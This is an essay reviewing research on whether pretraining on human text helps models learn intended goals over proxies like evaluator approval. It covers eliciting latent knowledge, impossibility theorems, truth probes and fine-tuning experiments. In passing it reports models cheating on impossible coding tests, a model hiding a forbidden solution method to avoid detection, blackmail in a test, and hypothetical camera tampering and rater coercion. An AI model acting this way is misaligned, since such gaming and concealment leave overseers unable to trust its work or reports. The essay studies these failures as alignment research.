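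Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that knowing human values doesn't imply having them. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and if it did, her predictions would get worse because she might confuse one drunk with another. Training that rewarded good predictions would therefore push her away from drunkenness.

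They also explain why people find this counterintuitive. A person can predict what an angry friend will do by becoming slightly angry and noticing what they feel like doing, which works because human brains share the same basic structure. A language model can't do this, so it has to learn to predict many kinds of people from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the machinery for predicting all these people to look very different from the machinery of being any one of them.

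The same conclusion follows from the quantity that pretraining minimises. For a text of N tokens it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A model lowers L by predicting the flattery of Lear's elder daughters as accurately as the refusal of the youngest. It gains by knowing how the goal differs from the proxy and never by pursuing either one.

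Pretraining text is evidence about the goals of the people who wrote it. If later feedback does not distinguish the intended goal from its proxy, pretraining can affect which goal the system adopts only through the prior odds. That influence may be large, but it will not necessarily favour the intended goal, even if the text includes cases where the two goals differ.

The Cosmos Institute essay concedes that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not thereby a saint, but argues that a system which has absorbed the whole range of human judgment gives post-training something to select from. The author says it would count against this view if base models showed no prompt-dependent tendency towards human behaviour, or if developers found it just as easy to align an agent that had never learned from any human language, demonstrations or feedback. Either result would be evidence about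 whether pretraining makes alignment easier, but neither would show which of the available characters produces a model's behaviour after training on feedback that fits several of them.

A stronger answer is that there may be no separate agent behind the character a model plays. In Qureshi's summary, the AI researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in language models operates through personas, the characters they play. If so, the aims that matter are mostly the character's, and a model that plays a character with good aims would act on those aims. But Evans also suspects that fine-tuning can change the character, even when every training example looks harmless.

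Research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives this answer some support. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, Anthropic found patterns of activity in the model that correspond to emotions and traced them largely to pretraining. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. A representation the model had learned by predicting other people therefore affected its own behavior, which one would not expect from the comparison with the actress. The finding does not show that this influence is good, and it does not depend on the model feeling anything.

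*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motivations could be quite unlike a person's and still be safe, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. This would avoid part of the dispute by lowering the standard that pretraining has to help reach. The argument leaves open whether the system behaves well in training only to avoid being changed.

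### Evidence that models represent intent and approval separately

If pretraining teaches the distinction between goal and proxy, researchers should be able to find it inside models. In an early study, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) gave language models pairs of short scenarios, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurt the writer's gums. They looked for the direction along which the models' internal representations of the pairs varied most, and used human labels only to decide which end of that direction meant "more pleasant". With an OpenAI embedding model, they could use this single direction to identify the more pleasant scenario 73.7 percent of the time. An older model trained on the full set of labelled examples reached 74.6 percent.

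So a model can represent wellbeing simply, as Wentworth predicted for values. But the test's correct answers were the judgments of people asked to take the view of a typical American, and the test included no cases in which those judgments were wrong about what was good for the person. It therefore can't show whether the direction tracks wellbeing or what people would call pleasant.

Work on lying comes closer to separating approval from intent, because a lie pleases its audience only while they lack a relevant fact. agarriga describes a 2025 experiment in which Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect lies, and used them in the reward for further training. The share of lies fell from 25 to 5 percent, and the probes kept working throughout without retraining. The activations must therefore have differed between lies and honest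 answers, even where the two might have looked equally good to a reader. But a model can know that a statement is false without knowing what the reader would want if they knew all the facts.

Other evidence comes from how models behave. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Mythos had, in rare cases, reached an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. This concealment is hard to explain unless the model distinguished what its evaluators would accept from what it had actually done. Similarly, agarriga writes that models that exploit flaws in their tasks will usually admit, when asked, that they are doing so and that it is wrong.

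Readers of *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* replied with cases in which models did not act on such knowledge. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that looked like what he wanted. Others attributed this to ordinary error, and a model that fills gaps with plausible text will tend to produce what the user hoped for without any intent to deceive. Another reader cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time, although the prompt told it not to write code tailored to the tests and to report any impossible task. Because the prompt stated the intended goal, the failures are hard to blame on missing information about what the developers wanted, though the model may sometimes have failed to recognise that a task was impossible.

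## Which proxies stay confounded in everything people have written

How much human text reveals about the difference between a goal and its proxy depends on the pair. People describe some of these differences every day and others only after someone discovers a mistake. For some pairs, nobody could have described the difference because writers could not tell the two apart.

| Intended goal | Proxy | When people write about the difference | Example |
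|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer | A long answer | Often | Readers complain about padding and praise short replies |
| Learning from books | Pages read per day | Often | A reader with a page target switches to lighter books |
| What a buyer wants | What the buyer approves at the time | Afterwards | A customer praises a product and later regrets buying it |
| A sound finding | A finding that reviewers accept | Afterwards | A journal retracts a paper |
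| A true answer | The answer the best-informed people would reach | Never | An error that nobody ever detects |
| Correct work | Work that the best available reviewers would pass | Never | A program too complex for anyone to check |
| What an evaluator wants | What the evaluator approves when all the evidence of harm is hidden | Never | A faked camera feed that no later check exposes |

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue, one participant recalls adopting the page target at 20 and drifting towards easier books. The other describes a day at a theme park where queues took up 95 percent of the time but only about 30 percent of the memory. A rating given the next morning would be too high, but anyone who had taken notes in the queue could write about the difference between the day and their memory of it.

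Human approval and actual intent differ visibly in a great deal of text. They are confounded only where the approval was mistaken and nobody found out.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Writers can record a mistake only if someone noticed it, even if only the person who made it did. So whenever writers describe a judgment as wrong, the best-informed people had come to think it wrong, and "true" and "what the best-informed people would conclude" give that judgment the same label. Mistakes that nobody noticed appear in writing as settled facts.

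This is worse than a shortage of examples. Suppose a reference work gives verdicts on a million claims. People first judged 10,000 of them wrongly and have since corrected 9,000. The corrections separate the truth from people's first opinion, but the remaining 1,000 errors favour the proxy. A model that estimates the truth and expects the reference work to agree will mispredict those entries, while a model of what people believe will get them right. If each gives its preferred verdict a probability of 0.9, as in the earlier calculations, the model of belief gains

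$$1{,}000 \times \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2{,}200 \text{ nats}$$

A model of what people believe predicts their verdicts better than a model of the truth only if their errors are predictable. If the errors followed no pattern, the best guess about the verdict would be the best guess about the truth. But people who share training, an interest or a blind spot tend to make the same mistakes.

Errors that nobody has noticed can still leave traces in text. Before Johann Galle first saw Neptune in 1846, astronomers had recorded irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and inferred from them that another planet existed. A model trained on text from before that inference could have predicted the recorded positions of Uranus better by representing an extra mass beyond it. But every list of planets in that text would have left Neptune out, so the model would also have learned to leave it out when asked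 to list the planets. A model can thus learn facts from text that none of the text's authors knew, while also learning to answer questions as they would have.

Fiction separates truth from belief a little further. A novelist can tell the reader who committed a murder that no detective ever solves, and a model needs to keep the facts of the story apart from the characters' beliefs to predict the next chapter. A model can learn from such stories that an error can go undetected. But nobody can settle the open questions of medicine or history the way a narrator settles what happened in a novel.

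### Learning from verdicts that people overturned

The best reply to this argument is that the record also shows how often people have been wrong. For much of the twentieth century doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. A model trained on thousands of such reversals could learn that human verdicts lag behind the facts, and that failed replications or reliance on one laboratory's work tend to precede a reversal. It could then infer that some verdicts in today's text are also wrong, although nobody has written down which ones.

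The corpus contains many reversals of belief, which separate the truth from what people believe at any given time. A model that treated the two as the same would predict each reversal poorly.

The lesson is weaker for a particular question. Suppose 5 percent of a field's settled claims have later turned out to be false. A model that extrapolates this rate will give each current claim a 95 percent chance of being true. Without other evidence, it will be less confident in each claim but still answer "yes" when asked whether the claim is true.

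If the model has evidence against a particular claim, perhaps from combining results that no person has read together, its answer can differ from the consensus. But well-informed people would also change their answer if they saw that evidence. Every recorded reversal ended with people reaching a new conclusion, so the record is as consistent with earlier conclusions lagging behind later ones as with conclusions lagging behind the truth. The truth therefore stays confounded with the conclusion people would reach if they investigated long enough.

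On most questions, a system that pursued that proxy would be hard to fault, and a person who relied on it would usually do better than one who relied on today's experts. Its answers would differ from the truth only on questions that people cannot settle even with help, or in situations where the system's own actions decide what people will be able to discover.

### Evaluators who can't be corrected

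In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, Ajeya Cotra considers how developers might improve human feedback for a powerful future system. They could have it talk to people who believe the Earth is flat while better-informed people score its honesty. They could also build a ladder, in which sixth-graders judge its conversations with third-graders, ninth-graders judge its conversations with sixth-graders, and so on. The system might learn from this that always being honest is safest.

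Cotra answers that developers eventually run out of better-informed evaluators, so the system could always behave as if the best available ones were watching. If the Catholic Church had trained it in the 1400s with only its brightest scholars as judges, the system would have learned to satisfy those scholars. We can see their mistakes now because we have the written record of the centuries since, but we have no later record with which to correct today's scholars.

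A wider range of evaluators helps with errors that differ between them, but not with errors they all share. Cotra also expects a capable system to pick up cues about who is judging, and to fall back on tactics that work on almost everyone, such as flattery. Prompting has a similar limit. A system told to act like an extremely wise and ethical person could comply by acting the way ordinary people imagine such a person would, and human text contains little that distinguishes the two.

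Requiring the system to justify its answers works well where checking is easy and decisive, as in mathematics. But Cotra argues that in economics or policy, the most persuasive argument is often not the most correct one, and that some evaluators are wrong about what counts as good evidence.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* gives an example of a goal and a proxy that extra training cases fail to separate. Developers place a system in a simulation where it could lock the simulated raters into suits that always press the thumbs-up button, and the real raters punish it if it does. That feedback fits "do not coerce people" and "do what the real raters will approve" equally well. The two rules lead to different behavior when the system can coerce the real raters, but feedback on that case would not be useful because it would come from the coerced raters.

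Like Wentworth, the participant who offers this example expects training on ratings to point a system at the rating process. The other participant is more hopeful, and suggests that a trillion examples of happy situations might narrow the concept down until only harmless questions were left open, such as whether the happy people were biological or simulated. But this participant would be horrified by a world of beings that acted happy without experiencing anything. Human writing about people enjoying themselves is about people who have experiences, so happy behaviour and experience occur together throughout it, except when someone is pretending. More examples would therefore do little to separate the two.

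Pretraining data contains no examples of work beyond human ability. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* points out that a model trained on human output learns to predict people with IQs of about 50 to 150, and that there is no text by anyone with an IQ of 1,000. The post also claims that such models understand human values in more detail than any single person does. Both claims can be true, because knowing what people value is not enough to tell whether a design that no engineer can follow would serve those values. The data also has no example of anyone judging such a design competently.

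### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned this difficulty into a research problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a vault that holds a diamond. A network called the predictor learns to forecast what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning algorithm searches for actions whose forecast looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so they still show the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor may have to represent the theft to forecast the picture correctly, and the developers want to extract that information.

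They therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the predictor's internal state, using training questions that people can answer correctly. Two very different reporters would get all of these questions right. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The evaluator simulator, which the report calls the human simulator, predicts what the cameras will show and what a person watching would conclude. If a thief replaced the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, while the evaluator simulator would answer that it is safe.

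Much of the report describes attempts to fix this with better data, and a reader's summary under ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* recounts several. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to deceive the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. The labels now include cases where the observers were fooled, much as the historical record includes frauds that were later exposed. But a reporter can fit these labels by simulating someone who sees through every trick the operator could invent, and it will still fail on tricks the operator could not invent. AI assistants could help people find more tricks, but they would also have to explain them, which might take more computation than running the predictor.

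ARC wants solutions to work even if tampering leaves no trace that any later action could reveal, and even if the steps leading to it have no similarity to detectable tampering that a person could understand. ARC suspects that in this worst case better data will not be enough, and that training will have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. It says such situations may or may not arise in practice.

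One proposal resembles the argument from overturned verdicts. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a thief who blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and the camera records nothing unusual. Between the ninth and tenth attempts, the direct translator's answers barely change, but the evaluator simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly, which would push them to extend what they learned from detected thefts to undetected ones.

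ARC objects that small changes in the predictor's state may not correspond to small changes in the world. If the predictor stored its picture of the world as sentences, inserting "not" would barely change its state but would reverse what it described. The extrapolation works when the model represents undetected errors much as it represents detected ones. That seems likely for ordinary fraud and honest mistakes, which people have often described, and much less likely for a deception that an algorithm found by searching for whatever looks good.

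Preferring simple reporters does not reliably favour the direct translator either. If the predictor tracked the vault particle by particle, a program that located the diamond among the particles could be longer than one that simulated a person looking at a screen. Pretraining on human text should ease this problem, because a model that learned about diamonds mostly from people's descriptions probably represents them in roughly human terms. But it also makes the evaluator simulator simpler, since the model has had to learn what people conclude from what they see.

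### The impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem with a causal influence diagram, a graph of which variables in a system's environment affect which others, with additional nodes for the system's decisions and its score. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time makes an honest mistake when they are wrong.

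The first result is that if a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers can then encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers, as long as they can tell which answers are correct.

The difficulty comes from what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity. Let S be the set of conditions under which training takes place, U the score the developers intend and Ũ some other score. The environment is ambiguous between them if, under every condition σ in S, the same policies are best for both:

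$$\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for all }\sigma\in S$$

By Lemma 1, if training may produce any system that performs optimally under the conditions in S, and if pursuing Ũ leads to very bad behaviour by the standard of U somewhere outside S, then training may produce a system that misgeneralises there. The proof takes a system that pursues Ũ perfectly everywhere. Because of ambiguity, this system is also optimal for U throughout training, so training may produce it. This extends the fixed-distribution argument to any environment and any pair of goals.

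Friedl and colleagues apply it to a system that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. After training, the system evaluates code with faults too subtle for the engineer to detect. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the training labels equally well, but they give different answers on this code.

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that do equally well in training, it may produce an evaluator simulator instead of an honest system. Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict. In that case, every system that performs optimally is an evaluator simulator.

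Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs and always misses one type of fault, which occurs in 20 of them. An honest system that spots the fault agrees with 980 labels, while a system that simulates the engineer agrees with all 1,000. If the engineer instead mislabelled 20 programs at random, no system could predict which ones, so none could expect to score higher than the honest one. Wherever people's undetected errors follow a pattern, rewarding agreement with the verdicts in human text likewise favors a system that simulates human judgment over an honest one.

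The theorems assume that the system and the developers share one set of variables, which removes the problem of translating between different ways of describing the world. Theorem 5.1 also requires that the system's answers affect nothing that its score depends on, apart from the score itself. That rules out tampering with the evaluator, so the theorem doesn't cover the vault.

### Whether pretraining breaks the indifference

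Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the condition that training is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one from any starting point. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, because a method that may produce any capable system may produce a bad one. The theorem's main contribution is to prove that an honest system and an evaluator simulator do equally well in training.

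Their example of a method that is not indifferent keeps training until the system passes a capability threshold, which excludes weaker systems. Starting from a pretrained model could break the indifference in another way. Suppose the model already answers factual questions by drawing on what it represents as true. If the feedback fits both honesty and evaluator simulation, gradient descent would do little to change this, because the answers are already right and the error is small. The model would then stay honest through training even though the data did not require it.

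The starting point could equally favour the evaluator simulator. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including errors they don't notice. A model that began fine-tuning with this habit would also keep it if every label fitted. The starting point would then break the tie in the simulator's favour, which is worse than leaving it unbroken.

Even if pretraining always led to honest systems, good behaviour in training would give developers no reason to rule out the evaluator simulator, because it behaves identically to an honest system there. Evidence from other fine-tuning experiments might help. Cotra writes that her views would probably change a lot if researchers repeatedly showed that a pretrained model had some ability, designed a reward that seemed to call for it, and correctly predicted that the model would do some other specific thing instead. That would demonstrate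 that they understood which solutions gradient descent prefers. The remaining option is to examine the model's internal representations directly.

### Looking for truth inside models

A language model could have separate representations of what is true, what people believe and what a particular speaker would say. Researchers test for this with probes, which Cundy and Gleave used to detect lies.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors on 12 datasets if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Even when the models gave Bob's wrong answers, probes could usually recover the correct ones from the activations, especially in the middle layers. So a model can keep a representation of the right answer while producing a character's wrong one. But the researchers designed Bob's errors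 and knew the correct answers. The experiment separates the truth from one speaker's opinion, which ordinary text often does too.

Common belief is a harder test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses false statements that people of a past era believed. It trained one probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, and another to distinguish what people of the era believed from falsehoods they did not believe. The two probes' directions in activation space were nearly at right angles, so a statement's position along one did little to predict its position along the other. The models apparently represented "people believed this" as distinct from "this is true".

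The truth probe, trained on plain statements without chat formatting, also worked on statements inside a conversation. Given a random true statement and a random false one, it scored the true one higher 92 percent of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99 percent of the time in Qwen 3 8B, compared with 50 percent by chance.

A standing criticism is that such probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement sounds instead of whether the model holds it to be true. *When Role-playing* acknowledges this and offers the near-right angle as partial evidence against it, since the era's false beliefs also sounded plausible. A second problem remains because people labeled the statements "true" or "false" from what they know now. The result shows that models separate the beliefs of an earlier era from what people accept today, but truth and present consensus are the same on the training statements, so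 a probe could have learned either.

If such a probe's output contradicted current opinion about some claim, researchers would not know at first whether the opinion or the probe was wrong. For many claims, they could run an experiment to find out. If experiments repeatedly showed that the probe was right, that would be good evidence that the model's representation of truth goes beyond what people believe, at least for claims that experiments can test.

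Consistency is another possible sign. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests models' honesty separately from their accuracy, treats a model's answers as its belief only if its answers to related questions are compatible. Larger models passed this check more often. The paper's appendix notes that researchers still dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. Even if they do, a popular misconception can be as consistent as a fact, particularly when thousands of writers have worked out its consequences.

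*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method where the answers cannot be checked later. The researchers asked models about 50 general questions on whether they, other language models or humans have subjective experiences, and about 140 more on particular senses and emotions. They then used classifiers trained on the models' activations to judge whether the models treated their own answers as true. Nobody could have supplied verified labels for the questions about language models, because nobody can observe from outside whether a system has experiences. The classifiers' results on those questions are therefore reliable only if what they learned from other statements still tracks truth there.

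## Fine-tuning experiments on whether pretraining changes which rule a model adopts

When feedback fits an intended goal and its proxy equally well, which one the model adopts depends on its pretraining. Researchers can study this on a small scale by fine-tuning a pretrained model on data that fits two rules, and then checking which rule it follows when the two disagree. The rules are usually simple ones about sentences or pictures, with one standing in for the intended goal and the other for the proxy.

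### Grammatical rules and surface rules

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two groups. Each task pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every sentence in the first group has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", as in "Some men were washing the car". Sentences in the second group have neither, as in "Some men washed a car", so a model can label the training sentences correctly with either rule. The two rules give different labels for the test sentences, such as "Some men were washing a car", which has the "-ing" verb but not "the". The test sentences also come from different templates, so recognising familiar sentence patterns doesn't help.

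A linguistic bias score summarises each model's choice by measuring how well its test answers correlate with the grammatical rule. A model scores 1 if it always follows the grammatical rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it has no systematic preference.

The researchers tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They pretrained three versions on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which had seen about 30 billion. They first fine-tuned every model on data that fitted only one rule, to check that it could use each feature. Most models did this almost perfectly, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words struggled with two of the grammatical features.

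When the data fitted both rules, the same models mostly adopted the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base favoured the grammatical rule with any consistency, and it still often adopted the surface rule. The models learned to represent grammatical features early, but preferred them only after training on far more text.

The preference also depended on which rules were paired. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted the label perfectly, and most models made little use of sentence length. But they strongly preferred a rule about capital letters to the grammatical rules.

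Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences with separating examples labelled by the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on a billion words switched to that rule somewhere between 10 and 30 such examples, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 30 and 100. The models pretrained on a million words never switched fully. RoBERTa-base had already partly switched without any separating examples. On these tasks, fewer than 100 extra separating examples could make up for 990 million words of pretraining.

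Some of RoBERTa-base's advantage may come from differences other than the amount of text. Its pretraining data included news and web pages, while the other models' data came only from Wikipedia and online books. RoBERTa-base was also at least as large as any of them. Warstadt and colleagues expected higher-level features, such as whether one sentence follows from another, to need more data than grammar does.

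### How later models break ties

RoBERTa is now an old model, and there is less evidence about its successors. A 2023 competition, in which teams trained models on roughly as much language as a child hears, reused some of the 20 tasks. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), scores were largely negative, and more pretraining data usually but not always raised them.

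Results from two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, show that training after pretraining can change which rule a model uses when several fit the examples it is given. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put a few ambiguous examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models on them. Both versions generally judged reviews by sentiment and not by length or the presence of a word such as "food". On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the base version tended to rely on shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions relied on meaning. The instruction training may have included similar tasks, which would have provided examples where the two rules give different answers.

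A more recent experiment tested a choice between two rules where pretraining gives little reason to prefer either. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples of an invented function with two inputs. In every example, the output was both 2 more than the first input and 2 less than the second, so both rules fit the training data. For the inputs 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. On inputs like these, where the rules disagree, the model followed the first rule 65.3 percent of the time and the second 34.7 percent.

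The first input was in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the preference may have come merely from position or script. Mishra and colleagues' models learned a proxy, choosing option A, even though their pretraining text contained strong evidence for a different rule.

### A few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data

Real fine-tuning data is rarely perfectly ambiguous. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studied MNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. When the second reuses the words of the first, it usually does follow, so a model can do well by looking for shared words. The HANS test set contains pairs where this method fails. For example, "The lawyer who met the judge resigned" contains every word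 of "The judge resigned" but doesn't imply it.

The second dataset, QQP, asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Its challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs with the same words in a different order. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the ordinary data and measured their accuracy on the challenge sets, in percent:

| Model | Pretraining text | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
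| BERT-base, untrained | None | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 77.1 | 39.5 |

On HANS, where guessing gives 50 percent, larger models and more pretraining helped a great deal. On PAWS they made almost no difference.

Tu and colleagues traced the gain on HANS to a small number of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. MNLI contains 727 pairs, about 0.18 percent of the data, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. The researchers removed pairs in which the second sentence does not follow, starting with those that had the most words in common. After they removed about 25,000 pairs, or 6.4 percent of the training data, most pretrained models did no better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random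 did not lower their scores.

So pretraining had made the models better at learning from the few examples in which shared words were misleading, but it had not taught them not to rely on shared words.

This also helps explain the poor results on PAWS. QQP has only 247 relevant counterexamples, and they are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, all the models soon reached 100 percent on HANS, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90 percent. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, and whether two of them are paraphrases can depend on a single word swap.

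Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT-base stopped improving on ordinary MNLI questions after about five passes through the data, but its accuracy on the counterexamples kept rising until about the tenth pass. An earlier study that fine-tuned the same model for a shorter time measured only 53.8 percent accuracy on HANS. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned the intended rule.

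Gao and colleagues fine-tuned newer models on a small subset of MNLI and repeated the HANS test on them. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 99.9 percent of the HANS pairs when the second sentence followed from the first, but on only 39.2 percent when it did not. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.2 and 45.1 percent. Both models were right on at least 92 percent of ordinary questions.

The small subset would have contained fewer counterexamples than the full dataset, so these figures don't show that newer models are worse than RoBERTa, only that far more pretraining text did not remove the habit. Both models are also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might need fewer counterexamples.

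### Unfamiliar inputs and biased data

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) separates two reasons why an image classifier can fail after training. The classifier may be given something new, such as photographs taken at night when it was trained only on daytime ones, or its training data may have been biased. For example, if 90 percent of the cats were indoors and 90 percent of the dogs outdoors, a classifier might rely on the setting and fail when the proportions change, even though it has seen both animals in both settings.

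They explain the difference with logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights $w_{\text{init}}$ and ends at

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp_{\text{ref}}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the pretrained weights in directions along which the fine-tuning data never varies. Fine-tuning leaves this part unchanged because each training step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights.

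For example, suppose every input has two features, one for the goal and one for the proxy, and each is either +1 or −1. If the two always match in the fine-tuning data, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If the weights start at 0.5 for the goal and 0.2 for the proxy, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong, training raises their sum to ln 9, or about 2.2, and they end at about 1.25 and 0.95.

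When the goal feature is +1 and the proxy feature is −1, the score is the difference between their weights, 0.3, and the model follows the goal with a probability of about 57 percent. If the two starting weights from pretraining were swapped, the model would follow the proxy with the same probability, so pretraining alone determines which feature the model favors.

Adding even a few examples in which the features differ makes the data vary in both directions, so the second term disappears and the final weights no longer depend on pretraining. This holds only if training runs until it converges, and training of real networks usually stops earlier. These networks may still rely on the easier feature, and the theorem gives no reason to expect pretraining to correct them.

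Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured how much better pretrained models did on altered data than models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on ordinary data. When they tinted the training pictures so that colour correlated with the label, then tested on pictures without that correlation, pretraining gave almost no advantage. This held at every strength of correlation they tried. Pretraining did help when the test pictures were upside down or had a random tint that was absent from training.

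On ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original, the best of 55 pretrained models gained only 1.80 percentage points. The largest model was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images.

In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, 24 percent of the women are blond but only 2 percent of the men, so a classifier can use gender to guess hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took photographs of women and made a second version of each, changing only the hair colour. A pretrained model fine-tuned on just 64 of these images was more accurate on its worst-performing group than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. The 64 images included no men, so the model relied on its pretraining to generalise to them. Models trained from scratch needed many more of the edited images to reach similar accuracy.

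These results fit those of Tu and colleagues more closely than they first appear to. HANS pairs look quite different from the 727 counterexamples in MNLI, so a model has to generalize from the counterexamples to unfamiliar sentences, and pretraining helps with that.

The web-text argument relies on the variety of what people have written, but variety mattered little in one study of images. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained classifiers on photographs, fine-tuned them to recognise wild animals in images from automatic cameras, and tested them on cameras in new places. Pretraining on 25,000 images helped noticeably, while 5,000 gave roughly no benefit. With the number of images fixed, quadrupling the number of categories made no difference, and models pretrained only on pictures of objects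 did as well as those pretrained on animals. The test involved new places but no conflict between two rules, so it provides little evidence about whether varied text separates goals from proxies.

### How rare separating cases can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how many training levels must separate the goal from the proxy when agents have no pretraining. They trained agents in three small maze games, with between 0.001 and 10 percent of the levels separating the two. In one game, a mouse learned to go to the corner where the cheese usually was. In another, it had to collect keys to open chests, and could learn to hoard keys it did not need. In both, ordinary training produced the proxy until about 10 percent of the levels separated it from the goal. In the third game, where a dish usually sat beside the cheese, 1 percent was enough. In CoinRun, a larger game, 2 percent had been enough.

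Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how training chooses levels so that rare separating levels count for more. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned there. A second algorithm looks for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them, so a proxy that loses little reward on average loses much more during training. They prove that an agent whose regret is at most ε under the worst possible choice of levels also has regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels it meets later.

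A version of the method that could edit levels, and knew the best achievable reward in each, kept agents on the intended goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was separating. Another version, which had to estimate the best achievable reward from past attempts, did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The separating levels in that game had few chests, so agents rarely scored well there by chance, and the algorithm underestimated how much reward they were missing.

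The method also needs a reward that is correct in the levels that separate the goal from its proxy. When the goal is actual intent and the proxy is human approval, those are the cases where the evaluator is mistaken. An algorithm that measured regret with the evaluator's ratings would miss them, because the ratings would be high.

### Stating the intended rule in words

When examples are scarce, developers can often state the rule they want. The obvious way is to put the instruction in front of every training example, but this does little to make a model choose that rule when the examples also fit another. Gao and colleagues invented a function, chose training examples that fitted two rules, and added a sentence saying which input to use. A model that ignored the sentence fitted the training data as well as one that obeyed it. When they tested the model without the instruction, it followed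 the stated rule between 37 and 56 percent of the time, depending on which input the instruction named and how.

Gao and colleagues therefore used the instruction to change the training objective:

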